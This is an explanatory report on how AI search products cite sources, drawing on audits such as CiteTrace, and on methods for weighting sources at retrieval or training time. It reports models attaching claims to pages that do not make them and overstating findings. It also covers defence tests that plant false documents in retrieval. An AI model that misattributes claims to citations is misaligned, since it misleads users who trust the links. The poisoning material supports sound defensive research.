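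## What AI search products cite and how often the citation misleads

Audits record what a model cites when it searches the open web and then check the cited pages, whereas in most experiments on conflicting sources, researchers choose what the model sees. The largest audit is CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues built from ten models' answers to 11,200 questions. They collected the answers between 26 March and 9 April 2026, downloaded as many of the cited pages as they could, and scored 761,495 citations.

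The questions come from 28 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming, where companies have a stake in the answer. Each model received only a question's title and a neutral instruction to search and answer accurately. Seo and colleagues queried the models through developer interfaces, so people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly may see different citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, tests consumer products and developer interfaces separately, because the products add their own systems for finding and citing pages.

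### How CiteTrace scores a source

Each citation gets three scores from 1 to 5, for purpose, suitability and fidelity, and a 1 or 2 counts as a failure. For example, a promotional page cited for a factual question gets a 1 for purpose. The failure rate for purpose was 5.1%, far lower than for the other two.

To score suitability, an LLM judge labels the page's subject and the kind of source, and a fixed matrix gives the score for that combination. The table shows the scores for two of the matrix's ten subjects.

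| Kind of source | Score on a medical subject | Score on an everyday subject | Share of all scored citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official institution | 5 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Research paper | 5 | 3 | 8.8% |
| News or magazine | 3 | 4 | 9.9% |
| Company | 2 | 3 | 21.1% |
| Wiki or forum | 1 | 4 | 13.5% |
| Blog or social media | 1 | 4 | 29.2% |

The matrix gives a personal blog a failing score of 1 on vitamin doses and a passing score of 4 on baking bread. Ten specialists in each subject rated the same combinations of source and subject, and their consensus was always less than two points from the matrix's score.

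The matrix gives each type of source a fixed score for a given subject, and the invented coffee study shows how coarse this is. The paper would score 5. The press release would too, because a university counts as an official institution, even though the release presented a correlation as a cause. The news story would score 3 and pass. Only the digest would fail, if a blogger or a company published it. The matrix also gives a systematic review and a single small study the same score. The overall suitability failure rate of 27.1% therefore measures how often models cite blogs, forums and companies on subjects that need better sources, but not how often they cite a retelling instead of the original.

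The judge also assigns the subject based on the cited page, not the question. The two subjects usually match, but a lifestyle blog cited for a health question could pass if the judge labelled the page "everyday".

### What the ten models cited

Research papers made up 8.8% of the scored citations, and blogs and social media supplied more than three times as many. The true share of research is probably somewhat higher, because Seo and colleagues didn't count preprints as research and couldn't score PDFs, which are a common format for papers and made up 9.4% of all citations.

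Overall, they retrieved 58% of the cited pages, which covered 63% of the citations. Their program could not retrieve 68% of forum pages and 55% of blog and social media pages, compared with 37% of academic pages. They therefore call the citation failure rates they report lower bounds. The rate for suitability may not be a lower bound, because they also acknowledge that the missing PDFs were mostly research and official documents, which would have lowered it.

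The mix of sources partly reflects the questions. For a programming error, a forum may be the best place to look, and it scores 5 in the matrix. Of the citations to pages about medicine, law and finance, 38.3% failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. Some of this gap arises because the matrix is strictest about medicine and law, but the failures can be serious. When a user asked whether probiotics prevent illness after swimming in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar model cited a blog on a probiotics site, and the citation failed on all three measures. The answer credited the blog with advice about swimming in natural waters, but the page was about swimming pool chemicals.

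### Whether the page supports the sentence

| Judge's label | What it means | Share of citations | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has related content but doesn't make this claim in this context | 6.1% | Yes |
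| Fabricated | The main claim isn't on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

The fidelity failure rate of 30.6% covers only the last two rows. If a model cited the coffee paper for "afternoon coffee cuts sleep", the judge should label the citation "amplified", and it would pass. In 38.8% of citations, the page does not fully support the sentence.

The 7.1% is lower than the rates at which models strengthened findings in tests of summaries and paraphrases. Many of these questions are about software, bicycles or tax forms, where sources often have no caveat to drop, so the figure probably understates the problem for scientific findings.

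A claim labeled "fabricated" can also be true. GPT-5, for example, cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge called this fabricated because the figure isn't on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of 99.4%. The model should have shown its calculation, but a reader could check it from the link.

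### GPT-5 and Claude Haiku

| Model | Official sources | Research papers | Blogs and social media | Suitability failures | Fidelity failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 18% | 5% | 8% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 19% | 7% | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 8% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Sonar | 16% | 7% | 34% | 30% | 34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 13% | 7% | 36% | 31% | 18% |
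| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 10% | 32% | 30% | 12% |

GPT-5 mostly cited suitable sources but often attached claims that weren't in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly reported its sources accurately but often chose unsuitable ones. For example, when asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, it repeated a list of risks from a fitness app's blog. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and suitability that no model avoids.

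The contrast in suitability is fairly secure, because it depends only on which pages each model cited. The contrast in fidelity is less secure, because the claims to check were extracted differently for different models. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues used the two sentences before each citation marker. The first of those sentences may have nothing to do with the link, which makes failures more likely. For Claude, they list the claim as coming from a data field called "cited_text". According to Anthropic's documentation, that field contains the source's own words, not Claude's. In the blood donation example, the "claim" matches the blog almost word for word, so the judge may often have compared a page with a quotation from itself. If so, the 12% of Claude Haiku's citations that failed would mostly have failed because the page had changed or loaded badly, or because the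 judge made a mistake.

A second audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), offers a check because it extracts every model's claims in the same way. It had 14 models write research reports with citations, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that sentence. Five of the models also appear in CiteTrace.

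| Model | Unsupported in CiteTrace | Unsupported in research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 61% |

The order is nearly the same, so Claude's advantage in fidelity is probably real. But the two Claude models' failure rates are about 2.5 and 3 times as high in the second audit, while the other three models' rates increase less than twofold. We would expect this pattern if CiteTrace were biased in Claude's favor.

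### How much depends on the provider

CiteTrace finds that differences between providers account for 96% of the variation in the ten models' average suitability scores and 88% of the variation in their average fidelity scores. Among individual citations, however, the model that made the citation explains only about 4% of the variation in suitability and about 9% in fidelity. A provider's average is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular link is good.

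Within those limits, the provider matters for suitability. With two models from each of five providers, differences between providers would account for about 44% of the variation in model averages by chance alone, far below the observed 96%. Most of the effect comes from OpenAI, whose models failed on suitability 12% of the time, compared with 25% for xAI and 30–31% for Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. Within OpenAI, GPT-5 mini failed nearly twice as often as GPT-5, so the model also has some effect.

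The provider's effect on citation fidelity is much less certain. Seo and colleagues extracted claims differently for different providers, which could itself create differences between them. Perplexity's reasoning model also failed about half as often as its ordinary one. Among the eleven commercial models in the audit by Onweller and colleagues, differences between providers account for only about 42% of the variation in factual support. The share of claims supported ranged from 52% to 77% among Anthropic's models alone. A developer who wants better sources should therefore start with the search system, but one who wants more faithful citations has good reason to compare models too.

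### The judge and the headline figure

All of CiteTrace's labels come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Seo and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of three people on 200 examples for each task. The labels matched 91% of the time for fidelity, 84% for the page's subject and 83% for the kind of source. Suitability depends on the last two labels, and if their errors are unrelated, both are right only about 69% of the time. The suitability scores are more reliable than that, because many errors don't turn a pass into a failure and the 200 examples included extra rare cases. They are still better for comparing products than for estimating the exact failure rate.

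The paper's abstract says that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, while the introduction and later passages give 90%. The underlying results are about answers rather than users. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers with citations had at least one citation that failed one or more of the three measures.

Such a rate rises with the number of citations. If each of n citations fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one failure is

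1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer, and 13.1% of them failed on fidelity. If every answer had 12.7 citations and each failed independently, 83% of answers would contain at least one failure. The actual share was 63%, because bad citations cluster in some answers and some answers cite much less than others. An answer with twelve good links and one link to a company blog counts as a failure, just like an answer whose only link is bad, so a developer could improve the score by making the model cite less.

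### SourceBench and its rankings

SourceBench, which Jin and colleagues published in February 2026, scores the cited page rather than the answer. Its eight measures are relevance, accuracy, freshness, neutrality, clear layout, the site's authority, and the accountability of the author and of the site's owner. Jin and colleagues collected 3,996 sources from twelve systems on 100 questions and combined the measures into a score out of 100.

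| Rank | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 89.1 |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 |
| 3 | Gensee | 81.8 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 81.5 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 |
| 6 | Exa | 80.1 |
| 7 | Google Search | 79.9 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 |
| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 |
| 10 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 |
| 11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 |
| 12 | Tavily | 78.3 |

GPT-5 leads by a wide margin, which agrees with CiteTrace's result for suitability. The systems in third to twelfth place are within four points of each other, and with only 100 questions, their order could easily change if the test were repeated. The scores come from a language model that Jin and colleagues calibrated on 45 pages graded by two students. They write that the model's average error stayed within half a point on the five-point scale, but their results show errors of 0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for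 freshness.

One of the paper's authors also works for Gensee, the company whose search tool came third. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it matters for the DeepSeek experiment. Gensee was the "good" search tool that let a simple model beat a reasoning model by 76.0 to 75.8. When the reasoning model used Gensee instead of Tavily, the supposedly worse tool, its score fell from 75.8 to 74.1. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a better search tool can replace reasoning.

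### AI answers compared with ordinary search

Google Search ranked seventh in SourceBench, in the middle of the AI products. GPT-5 had the smallest share of sources that also appeared in Google's first five pages of results, and Tavily, which ranked last, had the largest (55%). Jin and colleagues conclude that AI search finds good sources that ordinary search ranks low. But Google Search scored close to most of the AI products, so this may be true of GPT-5 and not of AI search in general. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a finding by Grossman and colleagues that Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini had few sources in common.

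AI Overviews are the machine-written answers that Google shows with its search results. In the most recent large audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and compared the AI Overviews with the ordinary results from the same searches. AI Overviews appeared for 96% of the questions and cited only 44% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. Compared with the ordinary results, they relied more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government health services and academic hospitals.

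Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on six standard criteria for health websites. The ordinary results did better on four, most clearly on whether a page had a credentialed author or a government or academic publisher, but all the differences were small. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the AI Overviews that had citations, which averaged 8.5 sources each. Pages further down any list tend to be worse, so comparing them with the top eight or nine ordinary results would probably have shown a smaller gap. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues of general, non-medical searches, in which AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results did. Ordinary search may have an advantage mainly in health, where Google has strict ranking criteria.

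The linked pages often did not support the text. After correcting for errors by the program that checked the statements, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported 57% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%). For example, when one parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the AI Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Some AI Overviews had no citations at all. This was more common for high-risk questions (18%) than for low-risk ones (6%), partly because the Overviews without citations tended to answer longer questions.

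They also graded the answers against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the answers to those questions made such a claim.

These grades were unrelated to how well the links supported the text, and AI Overviews without citations did as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer before looking for matching links. If either is right, giving better sources more weight would improve the links without changing much of the answer. This is less likely when the answer depends on a study published after the model's training ended, but most health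 questions have much older answers.

### More searching and worse citations

A research agent is a model that searches many times before writing a long report. In a May 2026 paper, Onweller and colleagues tested such agents on 130 questions. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who skims the linked page will usually find the right subject and could easily assume that the claim is there too.

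They also varied how many times two models could use their tools.

| Model | Claims supported with 2 tool calls | Claims supported with 150 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 17% |

Onweller and colleagues think that the models have trouble tracking which page each fact came from. Another possible reason is the study's scoring rule, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Longer research may produce more sentences that combine or interpret several sources, and the rule would check each of these against a page that was never meant to support it alone.

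This complicates the advice to trace every claim to its original study. The few extra calls for one digest shouldn't matter much, but a model writing a long report that traces dozens of findings would need to check each sentence against the page it cites before giving the report to the user.

### News answers and missing originals

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer news questions. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated information. Broadcasters have an interest in how AI products treat their work, but their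 journalists are also well placed to notice when an answer misreports a story. All four products have changed models since the study came out.

An older test, published in March 2025 as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, examined more directly whether AI search tools can find an original source. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results for every excerpt. The AI tools nonetheless invented links, cited syndicated or copied versions, and often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

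A copied article has the same words as the original, unlike a retelling of a scientific paper, so citing the copy mainly deprives the publisher of credit and readers. This test included Grok 2 and an early Grok 3, which are long out of date, and today's products may find originals much more reliably.

### What is known about newer models

Apart from the September audit of AI Overviews, the citation audits cover models that their developers have since replaced. No published audit appears to cover the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

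In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (November 2026), Sharma and Suchdev reported on 36 runs in which agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents and searched within them. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 18 of its reports from search results alone, although it could also open pages. The two agents had different settings and tools, so Sharma and Suchdev don't attribute the difference to the models. They also didn't check whether the cited pages supported the claims.

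For scientific questions, the most useful audit would record whether each cited page describes a study that the product could have opened instead. CiteTrace's public data would be a good starting point, since it includes the web address and source type of every scored citation. Researchers could take the news stories, blogs and company pages cited in answers about science and medicine, find the studies behind them, and count how often the answers repeated claims that aren't in those studies.

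## Weighting sources at retrieval time without retraining the model

If a search product cites too many blogs and too few papers, its developer can reorder the search results, hold a vote among the sources, change how much attention the model gives each document, or add instructions to the prompt. None of these methods requires training a new model.

### Multiplying relevance by a reliability prior

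The simplest method is to rerank documents by source type. The developer gives each type a reliability prior, a number set in advance for how far to trust it, and calculates

score = relevance × prior

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) sets priors for health information, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for machine-written text. The table applies some of these priors to the question "Does coffee make you sleep less?", with invented relevance scores.

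| Document | Relevance | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest on a blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| University press release | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| News story | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The coffee paper | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| A paper on caffeine and memory in bees | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Ranked by relevance alone, the digest comes first and the coffee paper fourth. Reranking moves the coffee paper to first, but it also puts the bee paper, which is useless for this question, above the digest. With these priors, a paper needs only 53% of a blog post's relevance to get the same score. An accurate explainer on a sleep scientist's blog would also rank below the bee paper.

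The priors also rank the news story above the press release it copied, although news stories are usually no more accurate than the releases behind them. They give a systematic review the same 0.95 as a single small study, so a developer who wanted to favour reviews would need a separate prior for them, like the grades in some medical systems. The method can therefore favour either original papers or reviews, but it is the kind of fixed ranking that critics object to.

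In a test published in July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, they reranked the 15 most relevant documents and chose the top five. Documents on the right topic filled 24 of the 50 top-five places before reranking and 36 after it, so precision rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

A prior contains no information about a document's topic, so it could improve precision here only because the trusted types of document happened to be on topic more often than the others. This may not hold on the open web, where a search can return many papers about caffeine.

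The method was much less effective against false documents. The collection included ten planted texts with misleading medical claims, labelled as machine-written or user-generated. They filled 16 of the 50 places before reranking and 14 after. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. An increase is possible because reranking can move a planted forum post, with a prior of 0.40, above a harmless page of unknown type, with a prior of 0.35. Planted documents with forged labels were even harder to move down the ranking.

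Precision depended on how far apart the priors were. On four of the questions, it was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 when the highest and lowest priors were 0.25 apart, and 0.80 when they were 0.65 apart. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further improvement. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from so few questions.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the priors after each question, using the correct labels as feedback. The priors for the four most trusted source types rose. The rest didn't change because none of their documents reached the top five, so this method may never raise a prior that starts too low.

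Reranking takes almost no compute because it needs only one multiplication per document. The developer has the harder job of labelling every page correctly and choosing the multipliers.

Better search results are useful only if they lead to better answers, which this test didn't measure. In 2025, Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, did measure answers. They used 611 claims for which a web search had returned both supporting and refuting pages, and took ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Their ranking formula adds credibility instead of multiplying by it:

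score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. With addition, even a completely irrelevant page gets the full bonus for coming from a trusted outlet.

Ranking by credibility lowered accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons with ordinary ranking, though always by less than five percentage points. The comparisons covered three open models, two overlapping sets of claims and several ways of scoring outlets. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlets often lacked the passage that would settle the claim. Removing pages from low-rated outlets didn't help much either. When they used only the website's own ratings, accuracy changed by less than one point.

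### Weighted votes

A developer can also let sources vote on the answer, with more weight for the reliable ones. On a yes-or-no question, if the sources make their errors independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weight for a source that is correct with probability p is its log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so two of them together get 0.81. If the better source gives the answer "no" and two of the weaker ones give "yes", the weighted answer is "no", which has an 80% chance of being right. Outvoting the better source would take six of the weaker ones, with a combined weight of 2.43.

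Agreement between sources counts for more when a question has many possible answers, because two sources that err independently will rarely pick the same wrong one. If there are nine possible answers and every wrong answer is equally likely, the answer the two weaker sources agree on is twice as likely to be right as the better source's answer.

The weights are correct only if the sources are independent. If six digests copied one press release, they should have a combined weight of 0.41, because they are one source. A system that counted them separately would give them a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outweigh the better source.

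### Estimating reliability from agreement

A weighted vote requires an estimate of each source's reliability. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, introduced a method called RA-RAG that estimates it without human fact-checkers:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Have a model answer a set of test questions once for each source, using only that source's documents. A source with nothing relevant abstains.
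3. Hold a weighted vote on each question and treat the winning answer as correct.
4. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that won. Its new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

Hwang and colleagues tried the method on real claims by two politicians and an account on X, using Google News for comparison. For the three sources, it estimated that 18%, 54% and 66% of the claims were true, compared with 17%, 61% and 74% according to fact-checks. They warn that specialised topics are harder because fewer other sources cover them. The estimates also go out of date, for example if someone hacks a reliable account.

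Consulting every source for every question takes many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has found four with relevant information. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system took the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance.

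Copying can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose the sources are one journal and four digest sites, and all four digests rewrite the same university's press releases. The test consists of ten questions about whether a study shows cause and effect. The journal's papers give the right answer every time, while the press office gets four wrong and the digests repeat its errors.

| Source | True reliability | Share of votes won | New weight |
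|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 100% | 60% | 2 |
| Each digest site | 60% | 100% | 4 |

The digests outvote the journal four to one whenever they disagree, so the method treats the digests' errors as correct answers. In the next round, the digests have 16 votes in total and the journal has 2. Repeating the steps doesn't change the result.

The developer could group pages that share an origin and give each group one vote. The digests and the journal would then tie on the four disputed questions, so the developer would need a tiebreaker, such as a prior that favours papers or a review by an independent team.

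Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from the retrieved documents themselves, with no test questions. An embedding program turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For documents i, j and k, the estimated distance of document i from the truth is

d(i) = ½ [δ(i, j) + δ(i, k) − δ(j, k)]

where δ is the squared distance between two documents. A document's credibility is 1/d, so texts that lie close to the others score highly.

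Suppose two digests of the coffee study are 0.2 apart and each is 1.0 from the paper. For each digest, d is ½(0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.1, which gives a credibility of 10. For the paper, d is ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9, which gives a credibility of 1.1. Each digest therefore appears nine times as credible as the study it misreports. This happens because the formula assumes that documents err independently, but copies share errors.

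Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It may not be rare in health news. When a press release exaggerates a causal claim, most stories repeat the exaggeration, so a search about the study would probably return mostly exaggerated accounts.

With credibility scores in the prompt, Mistral 7B, a small model, gained 2 to 7 percentage points in accuracy on four sets of short questions. Gemma 7B, another small model, gained more than 20 points on three of the sets and lost 4 on the other. The answers were short facts, so these results don't show whether the method can detect a missing caveat. It may well not, since an embedding program could represent "is associated with shorter sleep" and "shortens sleep" almost identically.

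The method takes fairly little compute, though the version that works through the prompt runs the model several times, with scores from different embedding programs. Neither system uses weights set by hand, which suits critics of fixed rankings. But the weights then depend on who publishes the most pages, and models already favor repeated claims even without a voting rule.

### Changing how much attention a document gets

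A language model gives each earlier word in its input an attention weight, which affects how much that word influences the next word the model writes. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel. Llama 3 8B, a small model, has 1,024 of them. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the attention that some of these heads pay to documents with low credibility scores.

The scores come from outside the method, for example from another language model. CrAM converts each score, s, into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

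multiplier = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It multiplies the attention on every word of a document by that document's multiplier, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The user's question keeps a multiplier of 1. The attention figures below are invented.

| Text | Credibility score | Multiplier | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee paper | 10 | 1 | 30% | 55% |
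| News story | 7 | 0.5 | 30% | 27% |
| Digest | 4 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| User's question | None | 1 | 10% | 18% |

The document with the lowest score always drops to zero in the adjusted heads, even if it is nearly as good as the others. Scores of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 would produce the same table. This is a serious flaw when a search returns three good papers.

To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues gave the model 100 questions, each with a false document. They measured how much less likely the wrong answer became when they blocked a single head's attention to that document, and picked the heads with the largest effect. They used another 100 questions to decide how many heads to adjust. Selecting heads mattered because adjusting every head in Llama 3 8B cut its accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 64% to 52%.

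The next table gives results for the same trivia questions. The model received four Wikipedia passages and, except in the first row, one false article written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also supplied the credibility scores.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No false article | 64% | 63% |
| False article, no defence | 37% | 28% |
| Credibility scores in the prompt | 50% | 21% |
| Documents with low scores removed | 58% | 54% |
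| CrAM | 62% | 56% |

CrAM repaired most of the damage, but removing the low-scoring documents did nearly as well. Removal also works with any model, whereas CrAM requires access to the model's internal calculations. Companies can use CrAM on their own models, and anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but a developer who builds on ChatGPT or Claude can't.

These models are long out of date. An article invented to support a wrong answer is also easier to score than a press release that overstates a real finding. CrAM could work with any of the three views, because it applies whatever scores it receives. A developer could make a model prefer original papers or guidelines by giving that type of source the highest scores.

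### Instructions in the prompt

Instructions are the easiest method to try, and the only one here that an ordinary user can apply. How well they work depends heavily on the wording and the model. In Deng and colleagues' test, putting credibility scores in the prompt helped Llama 3 but made Llama 2 perform worse than it did with no defence.

A description of the source may work better than a score. When Ge and colleagues added a short account of each outlet's bias and record for accuracy to the prompt, accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. A measure that weights true and false claims equally also rose each time. That second measure matters because about 80% of the claims were false, so always answering "false" would have been more accurate than nearly all of these results. Since both measures rose, the descriptions probably helped a little.

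Telling a model to disregard something is less effective than asking for something specific. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, the instruction sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. But GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%.

The shopping test by Song and colleagues showed the same contrast. Telling five models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap made them choose the favoured one 7 to 23 percentage points less often, whereas telling them that web addresses have nothing to do with price barely changed their choices. But the first instruction works only if the developer already knows which shop the model disfavours.

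The instruction that Schuster and colleagues tested against repetition bias only partly worked, but it reduced the effect of one user repeating a claim more than the effect of two users agreeing. That difference is desirable because a second user might provide real corroboration.

These results suggest that the instruction "prefer reliable sources" is too vague to achieve much. A developer who favours original papers could instead tell the model to trace each finding to its study before repeating it. One who favours reviews could tell it to search for a systematic review before relying on a single paper. A critic of fixed rankings might tell it to work out which pages share an origin and count those pages as one source. All three instructions require extra searches and reading time, but the developer can check the model's search record to see whether it followed the first two.

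No published experiment appears to have measured whether telling a model to prefer original papers makes its answers more accurate. Anthropic reported that rules about source quality helped its research system, which is encouraging, but it changed the prompts of the whole system and gave no figure for the effect of those rules alone.

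## Training models to weigh sources and testing what they learned

Reranking, voting and prompts don't change the model. If it tends to follow whichever claim appears most often, it will do so again on the next question unless someone intervenes. Training could correct this, but it needs examples of good source weighting or rewards for it. Nobody appears to have a large collection of these for scientific findings. Most researchers have trained models on something easier to label, such as a document's relevance or whether the final answer was right.

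### Fine-tuning on documents with credibility labels

In an early attempt, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, fine-tuned models to use credibility labels. They started from existing questions with known answers and labelled each retrieved document or sentence "high", "medium" or "low". They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled texts and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. Finally, they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to write these explanations themselves, by minimising

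loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | question, labelled texts, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th word of the explanation. The loss falls as the model gives each correct word a higher probability. An example for the invented coffee study might look like this.

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does coffee make you sleep less? |
| High credibility | "Adults aged 40 to 65 who drank coffee after 3 p.m. slept 20 minutes less per night, on average, than those who did not; our design cannot show whether coffee was the cause." |
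| Low credibility | "Coffee harms sleep, so give it up and you will sleep longer." |
| Explanation to learn | "The high-credibility text links afternoon coffee to 20 minutes' less sleep in middle-aged adults but can't show the cause. The low-credibility text claims harm without evidence. The answer is: possibly." |

A developer who favours original papers might choose these labels, but the labels in Pan and colleagues' training data came from a search program's relevance scores. The digest could easily have scored "high" there, because it resembles the question. The models learned to follow labels, not to recognise reliable sources, so someone still has to supply good labels whenever the models are in use.

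The skill carried over to a new kind of label. On multiple-choice questions about the news, where three quarters of the articles were fake and labelled accordingly, the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B got 44% right. The original model, with the same labels in its prompt, got 21%, which is worse than guessing. But a version fine-tuned on the same questions without labels or explanations got 38%, so most of the gain on this test probably came from fine-tuning in general.

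The quality of the labels mattered a great deal. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, perfect labels raised the model's accuracy from 34% to 63%. All of these models are now obsolete, but a newer one trained this way would depend on its labels in the same way.

### Training away repetition bias

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh its source and that instructions only partly helped. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Their method is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher here is a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and it always sees two conflicting tables once each. The student sees either the same input, U, or a version with one table repeated, R. Training minimises

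loss = λ·D(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + (1 − λ)·D(T(U) ‖ S(R))

where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answers A and B. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

D(P ‖ Q) = P(A) ln(P(A)/Q(A)) + P(B) ln(P(B)/Q(B))

The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing repeats. The second pushes it to give those same answers when a table appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the second term gets four times the weight. (Their appendix gives λ as 200, which must be a slip, because the second weight would then be negative.)

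Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 70%. The student gives it 65% without repetition, but only 40% when the table supporting B appears twice. The two divergences are about 0.006 and 0.184, so the loss is

0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184 ≈ 0.148

Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so training will mostly correct the student's response to repetition.

The training data consisted of 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, such as people and buildings, with the claims attributed to newspapers or private individuals. For the test, Schuster and colleagues used 361 other entities and two kinds of source that the student hadn't seen in training, government agencies and social media users. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

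| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against an unnamed source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The paper's headline result, that the method cuts repetition bias by up to 79.2% and keeps at least 72.5% of the original preference, comes from the first row. In the second row the preference more than doubled, so the trained model wasn't just imitating the original. For the "after" figures, the model was also given a prompt to assess each source's credibility, which may explain the increase.

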